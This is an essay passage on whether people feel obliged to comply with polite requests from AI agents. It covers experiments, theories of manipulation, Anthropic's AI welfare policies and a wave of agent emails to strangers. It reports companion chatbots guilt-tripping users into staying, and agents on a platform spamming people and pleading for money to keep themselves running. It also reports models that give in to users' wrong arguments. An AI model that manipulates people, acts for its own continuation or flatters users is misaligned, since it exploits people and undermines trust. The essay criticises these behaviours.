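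Applicants did not seem to resent being interviewed by an AI. They accepted offers about as often as those interviewed by a person, and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Convenience may explain this choice. Applicants found the AI less natural than a human, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

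This shows that people can still cooperate with a machine when told it is one. But Anna asked applicants for information they already wanted to give. Someone who hopes to be hired has good reason to answer fully, whoever asks, and may talk more freely without a recruiter's reactions to worry about. A borrower short of money or a stranger asked to donate, however, has to give something up to comply.

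Phone surveys are a better test of courtesy, because people who answer them usually gain nothing. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites an older study in which 24% of people dropped out of a survey conducted by an automated voice system, compared with 2% when a human asked the questions. Those early systems followed fixed menus and were probably tiresome to use, so people had other reasons to quit. Still, staying on the line is a very small favour, and almost everyone did it for a human interviewer.

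### Callers that pass for human

People often feel less obliged to comply when they know a machine is asking. The chatbots that sold as well as proficient workers did not disclose that they were chatbots. People who mistake an AI caller for a person may be as courteous to it as they would be to a person, and as reluctant to refuse. If so, the low compliance rates for recognisable machines would not apply to agents that pass for human.

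A caller's voice, which gave away the Chinese debt caller as a machine, is no longer a reliable clue. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) describes tests in which listeners hear an actor and a synthetic voice speak the same line, without knowing which is which. Some listeners pick the voice that sounds more like a real person, and others pick the one they would rather talk to. The two questions produce different rankings. A company could therefore choose a voice that customers like without choosing the one they are most likely to mistake for a person.

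A company also takes a risk when it passes its agent off as human. In the donation experiment, people who suspected a bot behind a human name gave the least, even less than those who accepted that they were talking to a bot. Disclosure laws may add a legal risk. But if only a few people see through the agent, the company could still benefit overall, since it would lose some goodwill only with them.

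Choi and colleagues expect that people may soon be unable to tell whether a phone caller is human, and may start to assume that every caller is an AI. If that assumption makes people less cooperative, human callers such as charity volunteers will also get curt answers.

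## Is it politeness that makes people comply, or something else?

Politeness is probably one of the weaker reasons people do what a machine asks. They can also comply out of trust, curiosity or other motives. An agent that wins agreement by being well informed, for example, is not exploiting politeness norms.

Each motive predicts something different when the circumstances of a request change:

| Possible reason for complying | What should happen if it is right |
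|---|---|
| Automatic habit | People comply just as often after learning that the asker is a machine, as long as it talks like a person |
| Belief that the machine has feelings | People who think it feels nothing comply less |
| Courtesy towards a person behind the machine | People comply more if they think a particular person will hear about a refusal |
| Wanting to see oneself as kind | People comply even when nobody will ever learn of a refusal |
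| Trust in the machine's competence | People comply less after it makes an obvious mistake |
| Curiosity | People comply less once they know what will happen next |
| Novelty | People comply less as they get used to the machine |
| Wanting to please the researchers | People comply less when they don't know they are in a study |

Someone who feels obliged to the asker will probably comply less when they can refuse without the asker knowing. Habit, a belief that the machine has feelings, and courtesy towards a person behind it could each create that sense of obligation. The other five motives don't depend on it.

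### Where an obligation to a machine could come from

In a 2000 paper, Nass and Moon argued that people are polite to computers out of habit. They described politeness as "overlearned", meaning that people have practised it so much that they no longer think about it. They rejected the explanations that people anthropomorphise computers or are deliberately sociable towards them.

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found a large difference in how people treated a partner depending on whether they believed it was a machine or a person. If habit were the whole explanation, that belief would have mattered little. In the study, 130 students discussed by text which items would best help them survive a plane crash in the desert. Everyone received replies from the same script, but some students believed they were talking to a computer program and others to a student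 next door.

Students who believed their partner was human wrote an average of 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for those who believed it was a program. They also made 11.9 remarks that concerned the relationship, such as compliments, thanks and the occasional hostile comment, compared with 2.8. Both groups rated their partner's expertise equally, so trust in its competence does not explain the difference. The 2.8 remarks to the program could reflect a weak social habit. But nobody in this experiment asked for a favour, so it shows only that people put less effort into the relationship with a machine.

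*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) suggests that people now have separate habits for machines. Someone who hangs up on a recorded sales call may be acting as automatically as someone who tells a human caller "sorry, not today". This would explain why people can be sociable towards machines yet refuse them easily. But the idea can fit almost any result unless researchers predict beforehand which habit a machine will trigger. The original theory has a similar problem because it applies only to machines with "enough" social cues, and as Gambino and colleagues point out, nobody has clearly defined how many is enough.

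Belief in a machine's feelings can explain some cases, as when people felt sorry for a robot that said it was afraid of the dark. But it is a poor general explanation, because many people are polite to AI without believing it can feel anything.

Sundar and Nass (2000) tested another possible explanation, that people are being courteous to someone they imagine behind the machine, such as its programmer. They concluded in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* that people respond to the computer itself. Everyone in the study had the same session at a computer, but some participants were told that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people already had the programmer in mind. The groups also differed in a second study, which replaced the programmer with a person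 on the network.

That conclusion may not hold for AI agents. Few people using a computer in 2000 had any reason to think about who had programmed it, but an agent that calls on behalf of a charity or a landlord usually says so. The person who answers may feel awkward about refusing the charity, even if they feel nothing towards the agent.

### Reasons that need no obligation

Some people help because refusing would make them feel unkind, no matter who asks. This motive should still apply in private, but it also seems weaker with machines. People who took advantage of a cooperative AI in the Trust game felt little guilt. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded from their mock job interviews that a computer interviewer "did not merit equivalent social status".

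Competence can win far more compliance than politeness seems to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

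Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it can supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The donation result also limits what we can conclude from the debt calls, where people complied less with a machine, because a capable enough machine can more than make up for any courtesy people don't extend to it. But facts help most when the asker has a case to make, as a charity does, and would help less with a bare request like "May I have your seat?"

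Curiosity helped explain why people stayed in a chat when an AI companion hinted that it had something left to say, and novelty may explain part of people's willingness to help robots. Researchers can fairly easily check for curiosity by telling people what will happen next, and for novelty by repeating the request over several weeks.

The wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. Paul Dourish raised this problem in his review of *The Media Equation*, the book in which Reeves and Nass set out their theory. People who know they are taking part in science may go along with things they would otherwise find silly. The results with robots fit this, since people were more helpful in the laboratory than in a corridor. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. One likely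 reason is that people outside a study can avoid the conversation.

### Arguing less with an AI

An AI can also gain influence because people don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with a co-author, S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that tried to change their minds. The researchers told them either that they were chatting with an AI or that they were chatting with another participant.

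People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing strengthens people's own views, because each reply makes them come up with another reason, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

People argued less with the AI because they saw little point in it. In pilot studies, Tomaino found that people thought an AI was less likely than a person to change its mind. Many said that it couldn't truly hold an opinion, or that its programming fixed its position. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. The same happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when people read a one-way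 message that they couldn't answer.

These participants were more reluctant to contradict the machine than a person. If politeness were the reason, they should have been more reluctant with the person, because contradicting someone threatens their face. Shechtman and Horowitz had seen something similar in the desert exercise, where students made more attempts to influence a partner they believed was human.

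It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size. In other experiments, the label made little difference. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes one in which people talked to ChatGPT about false political beliefs. ChatGPT was about equally persuasive whatever the researchers had told people they were talking to. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model argued with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and it could change their minds even when they thought it was a human expert.

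The difference in topics may explain the disagreement. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, so good evidence can weaken someone's belief in it even if they argue back. No fact settles whether morning exercise is better, so people's opinions on it may depend more on the reasons they come up with themselves.

Trust may also explain why people listen to an AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, experiments by Zakary Tormala and his colleague Lu found that people were more open to an opposing message if it came from an AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The participants read these messages, and Tomaino found no advantage for AI in that format. Both findings can be right, because people can be willing to hear the other side without being persuaded by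 it.

People may also lose less face when they give way to a machine. In a 2025 study reported by Reason magazine, people debated an opponent and agreed with it more when they believed it was an AI. The researchers speculated that losing to an AI hurts people's egos less. If so, having less face at stake makes it easier both to refuse a machine and to admit that it is right. An agent would then gain more compliance by arguing its case than by making people feel rude for refusing.

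AI models often change their answers when users disagree, despite the belief that they never do. University of Arizona News describes a study in which seven AI models gave way to users' mistaken arguments. Telling people this might make them argue more, but arguing is only useful when an agent is trying to persuade them, and they can refuse to do it a favour without arguing.

### An experiment that would isolate courtesy

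Researchers could isolate the courtesy obligation by varying both who makes a request and whether people have to refuse the asker directly. Suppose a charity phones people and asks for ten minutes of unpaid help. It tells some people that the caller is a person and others that it is an AI, but uses the same voice and script for everyone. Like Tomaino's experiments, this would involve deceiving some participants.

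Half of each group must answer the caller aloud. The other half answer after the caller has hung up, by pressing one key to help or another to refuse, and they know the caller will never learn their choice. A third group gets the request as a written notice, so they should not feel they owe anyone an answer. Half of them speak their answer for a computer to record, and the rest press a key.

The compliance rates in this table are invented:

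| Who asks | People must refuse aloud | People can refuse silently | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| A disclosed AI | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| A written notice | 31% | 28% | 3 points |

When people have to answer aloud, their compliance rate is 20 points higher if a human makes the request than if an AI does. Some of that gap could come from trust, curiosity, or wanting to feel kind. But these motives also affect people who can refuse silently, and for them the gap is only 3 points. The other 17 points come from people feeling they owe a human more courtesy than an AI.

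The same calculation works along the rows. Having to refuse aloud adds the effort of saying no (E) and any obligation to the asker (O):

Person: E + O(person) = 25

AI: E + O(AI) = 8

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels out the effort and again leaves 17 points. This is only the difference between the two obligations, so it cannot show whether people feel any obligation to the AI. For that we can use the written notice. Nobody owes a notice courtesy, so its 3 points must be effort alone. Subtracting them from each line leaves an obligation of 5 points for the AI and 22 for the person.

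Now suppose that 37% of people, instead of 32%, had agreed to the AI's request when they could refuse silently, and that 40% still agreed when they had to answer aloud. The difference would be 3 points, the same as for the notice, so courtesy would add nothing. Researchers who measured only the 40% could not distinguish these two cases.

The calculation assumes that refusing aloud takes the same effort with every asker, and that the motives simply add up. They would not if, say, nearly everyone agreed even in private, because courtesy could then add very little. The details of the set-up also matter:

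- People must believe that a silent refusal stays secret. Heyselaar's participants may have assumed that two separate computers were connected.
- Everyone must hear the whole request and make a choice. Otherwise the silent group will include people who didn't notice or understand it, as may have happened with the robot that asked for directions.
- Researchers should count the help that people give, because borrowers broke more of the promises they made to an AI.
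- People should not know that they are in a study, and the researchers must record both kinds of refusal. Otherwise some people may comply to please the researchers.

The experiment would also have to be large. At these rates, about 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 17-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 5-point effect of obligation to the AI would take about 2,700 people per group. The experiment with the 300-question form had 22.

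### Which existing studies come closest

The best real-world evidence comes from human fundraisers. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door. One group of households got no warning, a second found a flyer on their doorknob with the exact time of the visit, and a third got the same flyer with a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick. The three groups contained 7,668 households, according to the study's registration, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

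DellaVigna and colleagues found that a flyer announcing a fundraiser's visit reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10% to 25%. When the flyer included a box that people could check to decline the visit, giving fell by 30%, and most of the lost donations were under $10. People who want to give have no reason to avoid the fundraiser, so many of these small gifts were probably a way to avoid saying no.

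DellaVigna and colleagues also estimate that saying no to a fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity was in the same state, but only $1.40 when it was elsewhere. The same kind of fundraiser asked in both cases, so people seem to have cared who the fundraiser was working for. This supports the idea that people could extend to an AI agent some of the courtesy they feel they owe its principal. On average, the visits left households worse off, even counting those who were glad to give.

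The flyer let people avoid the request, which is not quite the same as silently refusing it. Some who stayed away might have agreed after hearing what the charity did. The three researchers said in a 2012 article for Oxford University Press that they expected similar pressure in phone campaigns and charity auctions, but less in mail. An AI agent that phones people would therefore be a better test of this pressure than one that sends emails.

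The Pittsburgh lottery experiment comes closer to the silent version, because choosers could reconsider after the adviser had left. But the adviser was human, so neither study shows what would happen with a machine adviser.

The closest study with machines is still Nass's computer-tutor experiment. A third group of ten students answered on paper, and they too gave lower ratings than those who answered on the computer that had taught them. A second study with 30 people found the same pattern with talking computers. Answering elsewhere is much like refusing silently, but people give up nothing by rating kindly. The effect also did not appear in Heyselaar's replication.

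Newer studies with AI each lack part of this design. The donation experiment with "Jessie (bot)" varied the label but gave people no private way to refuse. People leaving the companion called Jessie could click a button without replying, but all of them had that option, and there was no comparison group leaving a human. A charity that already uses both human and AI callers could run the full experiment by letting a randomly chosen half of the people it phones answer by keypad after the caller has left the line.

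## When does an appeal to courtesy become manipulation?

An appeal to courtesy becomes manipulation when it misleads people about whom a refusal would hurt or who gains if they agree. A machine that says "please" usually doesn't mislead people about either. A companion chatbot probably misleads users when it claims to be hurt that they are leaving, and an agent may mislead them when it hides whom it acts for. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so some requests count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

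Manipulation is also different from exploitation. A chatbot that tricks a patient into keeping a useful check-up manipulates the patient but doesn't exploit them. A company that asks strangers for free help may be exploiting them, even if the request is honest and therefore not manipulative.

To tell whether someone acted against their own interest by complying, it is better to ask whether they would make the same choice if they could refuse unnoticed than to ask what they gave up. Every favour means giving something up, and people are often glad to help. In the Pittsburgh lotteries, many people who had taken the worse option in front of the adviser changed their minds once he had left, so by their own judgement their first choice had been against their interest.

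### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants to change Tonya's mind but has run out of good reasons to give her and doesn't want to use force. He could charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to withdraw his friendship. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

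One answer comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), who define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They focus mainly on online services that exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. One of the cases in their *Online Manipulation* (2019) is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. Manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices, more serious, so on their view it can wrong a person who loses nothing else.

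Guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A possible reply from the philosopher Radim Belohrad is that only the intention behind the influence needs to be hidden. A user may notice that a chatbot is pressing them to stay without realising that the company profits from longer chats.

Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles guilt trips better. He argues that people manipulate others by trying to give them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt when they have done nothing wrong. Making someone feel guilty might not be manipulation if they were about to do something terrible. The test is whether the influencer considers the guilt faulty, so a person who sincerely but wrongly thinks it is deserved isn't manipulating anyone.

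That focus on intentions makes the account hard to apply to AI, since a chatbot may learn in training to plead with users without anyone at the company deciding it should. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes such unwitting manipulation more likely, even when the people using it mean no harm.

A third account, which treats manipulation as careless influence, is meant to cover such cases. On this account, people manipulate others when they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons to act. They need not lie or hide anything. This definition may be too broad, since it could include a waiter who smiles at customers because smiling brings in tips.

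Some philosophers instead define manipulation as a kind of pressure. Appeals to courtesy fit this definition well, because the fear of seeming rude makes refusing unpleasant. But pressure alone can't be enough, or Milgram's students would have manipulated subway riders just by asking for their seats.

### Four requests

The accounts give different verdicts on four requests that a machine might make:

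| Request | Hidden influence? | Faulty belief or emotion? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot asks a passer-by to press a lift button | No | No | No, if it really needs the help |
| A companion says it will be hurt if the user leaves | Only if a hidden intention counts | Yes, unless the company believes the claim | Yes, if the company just wants longer chats |
| A disclosed AI fundraiser asks politely by phone | No | No, if it describes the charity truthfully | Depends on how the charity chose the script |
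| An agent asks a stranger for an unpaid favour without naming its principal | Probably | Yes, if it encourages a wrong idea of who benefits | Yes, if it omits the name because people would refuse |

The delivery robot's request is the easiest case to judge, and it isn't manipulative. The robot openly asks for help it needs, and the passer-by loses a few seconds. The delivery company gets a little free labour, but most people can work that out. The request would become manipulative if the robot falsely claimed that it would be scrapped for arriving late.

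The companion's plea is manipulation on Noggle's account if the company knows that the chatbot won't be hurt. It is less clear whether the plea is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because users can see that the chatbot is trying to make them stay. That account applies better to the chatbot's hint in De Freitas's experiment that it had one more thing to say. People did not hold this hint against the company.

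The fundraiser is harder to judge. Suppose two charities use the same truthful script. One wrote it to explain why it needs money, while the other tried hundreds of scripts and kept the one people found hardest to refuse. On the careless-influence account, only the second charity is manipulating people, although everyone who answers the phone hears the same words and can't tell which kind of charity is calling.

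The second charity could reply that a caller has to use some tone of voice, so it may as well use the one that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close. Likewise, any way of asking affects people, but the charity can still avoid choosing a script because it makes refusing awkward.

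In the last case, an agent might message someone who lives near a café and ask them to check whether it is open. The resident may picture a tourist with heavy luggage when the answer is for a market research company. If the agent encourages that mistake, it is manipulating the resident on Noggle's account. If the resident doesn't wonder who is asking, they have no false belief, but they still lack a fact that might have changed whether they helped.

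Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a new section on deceptive activity, which covers efforts to hide who is behind a message. The company wrote this section in response to networks of fake accounts and invented news sites, so it may not apply to a single request for a favour.

### Does anyone owe a machine courtesy?

There is a simple argument that any machine that appeals to courtesy is misleading people:

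1. Courtesy protects the face of the other party.
2. A machine has no face to protect.
3. So nobody owes a machine courtesy.
4. A machine that appeals to courtesy gets people to comply because they believe they owe it courtesy.
5. So it relies on a false belief.

If this is right, a company that knows it and still encourages the belief is manipulating people on Noggle's account.

The first premise omits that courtesy also protects the face of the person being courteous. Someone in a crowded lobby could help a robot because snapping at it might make them look unpleasant to everyone else there. They could do this without any false belief about the robot.

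The second premise is plausible for today's machines. A machine that wants nothing has no self-image it wants others to respect. If users give a chatbot bad ratings, the company is the one that minds. Some AI companies, however, consider it an open question whether AI systems want anything.

The fourth premise is the weakest. People can feel obliged to a machine while knowing they owe it nothing, much as they can be afraid to step onto a glass floor they know will hold them. Since Noggle's account covers emotions as well as beliefs, the argument still works if we conclude that the machine relies on either a false belief or a misplaced feeling.

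Appeals to courtesy also differ in whether they make a claim about the agent itself. A chatbot that says "you're hurting me" makes such a claim, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. A robot that says "please" is only following the ordinary conventions for making a request. The argument gives strong reason to object to claims like the chatbot's, but little reason to object to ordinary good manners.

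### The person behind the machine

One objection is that whoever the machine represents may deserve courtesy even if the machine doesn't. Hanging up on a charity's AI agent may be rude to the charity, just as tearing up a letter in front of the postman may insult whoever wrote it. The results of DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people care whom a fundraiser represents.

There is a good defence of an AI fundraiser that discloses that it is an AI. If it names a real charity and reports back what people say, a refusal may well disappoint someone. The discomfort of refusing then fits the facts, and the charity can benefit from it without misleading anyone.

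But people owe less courtesy to an absent principal, such as a charity whose AI agent phones them, than to someone standing in front of them. Most would not feel they had to answer a charity's letter, and a phone call from an agent may be closer to a letter than to a visit. A refusal can't embarrass anyone at the charity if nobody there hears about it. The charity may still deserve a donation for its work, but not because refusing would be rude.

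The objection doesn't justify the companion's appeal, because the companion claims that it will itself be hurt. The company loses some revenue when a user logs off, but few users would stay out of courtesy to its shareholders. The objection doesn't justify the appeal made for the unnamed principal either, because a stranger can't judge whether someone deserves courtesy without knowing who they are.

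### What if AI systems have interests of their own?

The second premise would be false if AI systems cared how people treated them. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. In August 2025, it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users of its consumer apps, mainly as part of its work on potential AI welfare. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) calls the company "highly uncertain" about whether the models have any moral status, and presents the feature as an easy precaution in case they do.

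Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found that it consistently avoided harmful tasks. The model also showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with real users who wanted harmful content, and in simulated conversations it tended to end such chats when it could. It may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic tells it not to end chats with users who might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Users who are cut off can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

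On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a new usage policy that includes a rule against abusive behaviour towards its models. The policy took effect on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes its ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research remain allowed.

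Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the main penalty is still that Claude ends the chat, and that the rule does not explicitly mention banning users. However, a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn, limit or suspend anyone it suspects of breaking its rules.

Nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious beings who could need protection. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15% to 20%, and that the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV reject the idea that AI could be conscious. A model's estimate about itself is weak evidence, because the model learnt from human writing on the same question.

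For a similar reason, complaints of pain are weak evidence. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a September 2026 preprint, *The Pain Axis*, by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg. They examined 25 open-weight models and found a pattern of internal activity that responded to harm aimed at the model, but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened the pattern, the models began to describe themselves as worthless and more often chose to delete files, including their own weights. A fear pattern of the same strength did not lead to the same choices.

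The finding suggests that such words can reflect something specific inside a model, but it does not establish that the model feels anything. It also means that a developer can produce desperate pleas by turning up a number. A hobby project called the AI Torture Chamber did this with a small model, which then wrote that it was "broken". A user who reads such a plea can't tell whether it reflects the model's ordinary state or a setting that someone chose.

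Even if AI systems have an interest in not being abused, that doesn't give them an interest in being obeyed. It isn't cruel to decline to press a lift button for a robot or to say goodnight to a chatbot. Anthropic's rule is consistent with this, since it allows pushback and doesn't require users to stay in a chat or do what Claude wants.

The companion's plea is the difficult case, because it would be true if the chatbot suffered whenever its user left. The user's guilt might then be appropriate, and the plea would no longer clearly be manipulative under Noggle's account. But the company would have built something that suffers when customers log off and would be earning money from their concern for it. The company's duty to change the design would be much stronger than the user's duty to keep chatting.

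A company that is unsure whether its chatbot has feelings can't use this defence. If it thinks there is a 15% chance that the chatbot feels anything, "I'll be hurt if you go" claims far more than the company believes. An honest message would mention a small chance that the chatbot minds, and would probably keep fewer people in the chat.

### Could rules against cruelty make people feel more obliged?

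Rules against cruelty to AI might make people more compliant by suggesting that a machine can be wronged. SmarterArticles points out that Anthropic lists its ban on cruelty to Claude alongside bans on bullying people and promoting animal cruelty. In *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (2026), Timandra Harkness warns that the rule may lead people to see AI as human. If she is right, people may also find it harder to refuse an AI's requests, although the rule does not cover requests.

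The rule may have only a small effect, because few people read usage policies and it doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. News coverage reached more people, but much of it was about the dispute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports a backlash and a debate over whether software should be treated like a person. People who find the rule absurd might even become curter with machines because they resent being told how to behave.

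Claude's ability to end conversations could also make users feel less obligated, because it makes leaving more normal for either side. Users who are polite only because they fear being cut off are being prudent, and have no reason to stay longer than they want.

Researchers could test this quite cheaply by showing some people the rule on cruelty and others an unrelated rule from the same policy. An AI would then ask everyone for a small favour, and half of each group could refuse unnoticed. If the cruelty rule strengthens the obligation to be courteous, it should raise compliance mainly among people who would have to refuse the AI directly.

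The effect would matter most if companies used it deliberately. A companion app could tell users that ignoring its chatbot is cruel, which would turn a precaution meant to protect the model into a way to keep customers. Anthropic's rule doesn't support this, but a user who has only seen the headlines might not know that.

### Good manners for one's own sake

People may also have reasons to be polite to machines regardless of what machines are. Immanuel Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, and something similar could be true of people who are rude to chatbots. The office worker who did not want to get used to being rude, even to a robot, had the same concern. On this view, being courteous to a machine involves no false belief, because people do it for the sake of their own character.

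The argument that courtesy to machines maintains good habits towards people is a reasonable defence of saying "please" and "thank you", provided that such habits do carry over. But it gives nobody a reason to comply with a machine's requests. Someone who tells a robot "sorry, I can't" practises good manners just as well as someone who helps it, and turning people down kindly is a useful skill. A person who agreed to every polite request from a machine would be practising compliance, and could find it harder to refuse a human salesperson.

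## What changes when such agents are deployed in large numbers?

Large numbers of AI agents can burden people with polite requests even if almost everyone refuses. Each request costs an agent's operator very little, so a campaign can be worthwhile for the operator when one person in a hundred agrees, even though the other ninety-nine have to refuse. How hard it is to refuse depends mainly on how the request arrives, since turning away a fundraiser at the door is unpleasant but deleting an email takes a few seconds. The agents that contacted strangers in 2025 and 2026 mostly used email, and they seem to have annoyed far more people than they persuaded.

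### Why people stop asking and agents don't

Embarrassment limits how much people ask of strangers, as Milgram's students found in the subway. Even someone who felt no embarrassment would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 requests at five minutes each.

An asker who cares only about the result should keep asking as long as

p × v > c

A request is worth making when pv ≥ c, where p is the chance that someone agrees, v is the value of a yes to the asker, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a favour is worth $20. A person who spends five minutes asking, and whose time is worth $1.60 for those five minutes, needs at least 8% of people to agree, or more if the person finds asking embarrassing. An agent that can send a message for one cent needs only one yes in 2,000 requests.

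The formula leaves out the burden on people who refuse, because it doesn't fall on the asker. Considerate people take that burden into account anyway, but an agent will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

Labour costs also limit campaigns run by people. In the door-to-door experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues, a local children's hospital netted only 24 cents per household, and an unfamiliar charity from another state netted nothing. Such results give a charity little reason to knock on more doors. If agents could ask at almost no cost and raise even half as much, the charity would have a reason to contact everyone.

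### What the refusals cost

Suppose a person asks 100 people for a favour and 10% agree, which is 10 people. An agent asks 100,000 people and only 1% agree, since people usually comply less when they know a machine is asking, but that is still 1,000 people.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100,000 |
| People who agree | 10 | 1,000 |
| People who refuse | 90 | 99,000 |
| Refusals for each yes | 9 | 99 |
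| Total cost at $3.80 per refusal | $342 | $376,200 |
| Total cost at $1.40 per refusal | $126 | $138,600 |

The two dollar figures are DellaVigna and colleagues' estimates of how bad it felt to turn away a fundraiser for the local hospital and for the out-of-state charity. They depend on assumptions about how generosity varies from person to person, and the hospital figure ranged from about $2.40 to $5 under the alternatives the researchers tried. The researchers also sent people to ask households to complete a short survey, and estimated that refusing felt as bad as losing $6.20.

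Some people who say yes are worse off too. About half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. A visit on behalf of the hospital left the average household, donor or not, $1.10 worse off, more than four times what the hospital netted.

These prices are almost certainly too high to apply to an email from a machine. The pressure in the experiment seems to have come from the person at the door, since only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online.

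But the agent does more harm overall unless refusing it costs people less than about a third of a cent each time. At $3.80 per refusal, the 90 refusals the person receives cost $342 in total, which is about a third of a cent for each of the 99,000 refusals the agent receives.

Just reading the message probably costs more. If each of the 99,000 people spends ten seconds on it, they lose 275 hours in total, worth about $5,500 at $20 an hour, even if nobody feels obliged to reply.

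The operator spends $1,000 on messages and gets 1,000 favours worth $20 each. On these invented figures, the gain is larger than the value of the time wasted, so sending a huge number of requests isn't always harmful on balance. But if each refusal felt even a tenth as bad as turning away the hospital's fundraiser, the total discomfort would be equivalent to losing about $37,600, nearly twice what the operator gains. In both cases, the operator benefits while the recipients bear the losses.

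### Agents that write to strangers

In September 2026, journalists and academics began reporting large numbers of emails from iLands, a platform where people set up agents that look for paid work online. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the agents use their earnings to pay for the computing they run on. In the emails, the agents offered to check facts for $20, describe street-view images or explain what an AI agent is.

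Jeff Sebo, who studies AI welfare at New York University, received about 40 emails from AI agents in a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for donations or paid work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen in three days, most offering to do the freelance writer's research for around $25. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) reports that another agent asked for free publicity for a five-page game adventure.

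Some agents appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one called Yun, which wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its token budget "drains with every action". Its profile picture looked like a child. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* reports that another agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to help fund its continued existence.

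These pleas are like Jessie's "I need you", except that they may be partly true, because an iLands agent may well stop running when its budget is gone. But the agents are asking strangers to relieve a need that the company created when it chose to make agents earn their upkeep.

A deadline can have the same effect. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email in which an agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent's rules forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked, but evidently did not stop it from writing to a stranger.

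In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email that wasn't pushy. The agent that sent it had looked into his publishing tool and offered to write a memo about it. It ended with "no is a complete answer", so he didn't have to explain a refusal. He still had to read the email, though, and wondered who would take responsibility if he replied.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that neither the platform nor a person had directed the emails. If so, many agents may have decided separately that Sebo was a good person to ask. Unlike a person who had written to him 40 times, an agent that has written once can't know that it is part of a nuisance unless the platform keeps count. Tang said that iLands was still reviewing how to prevent such duplication.

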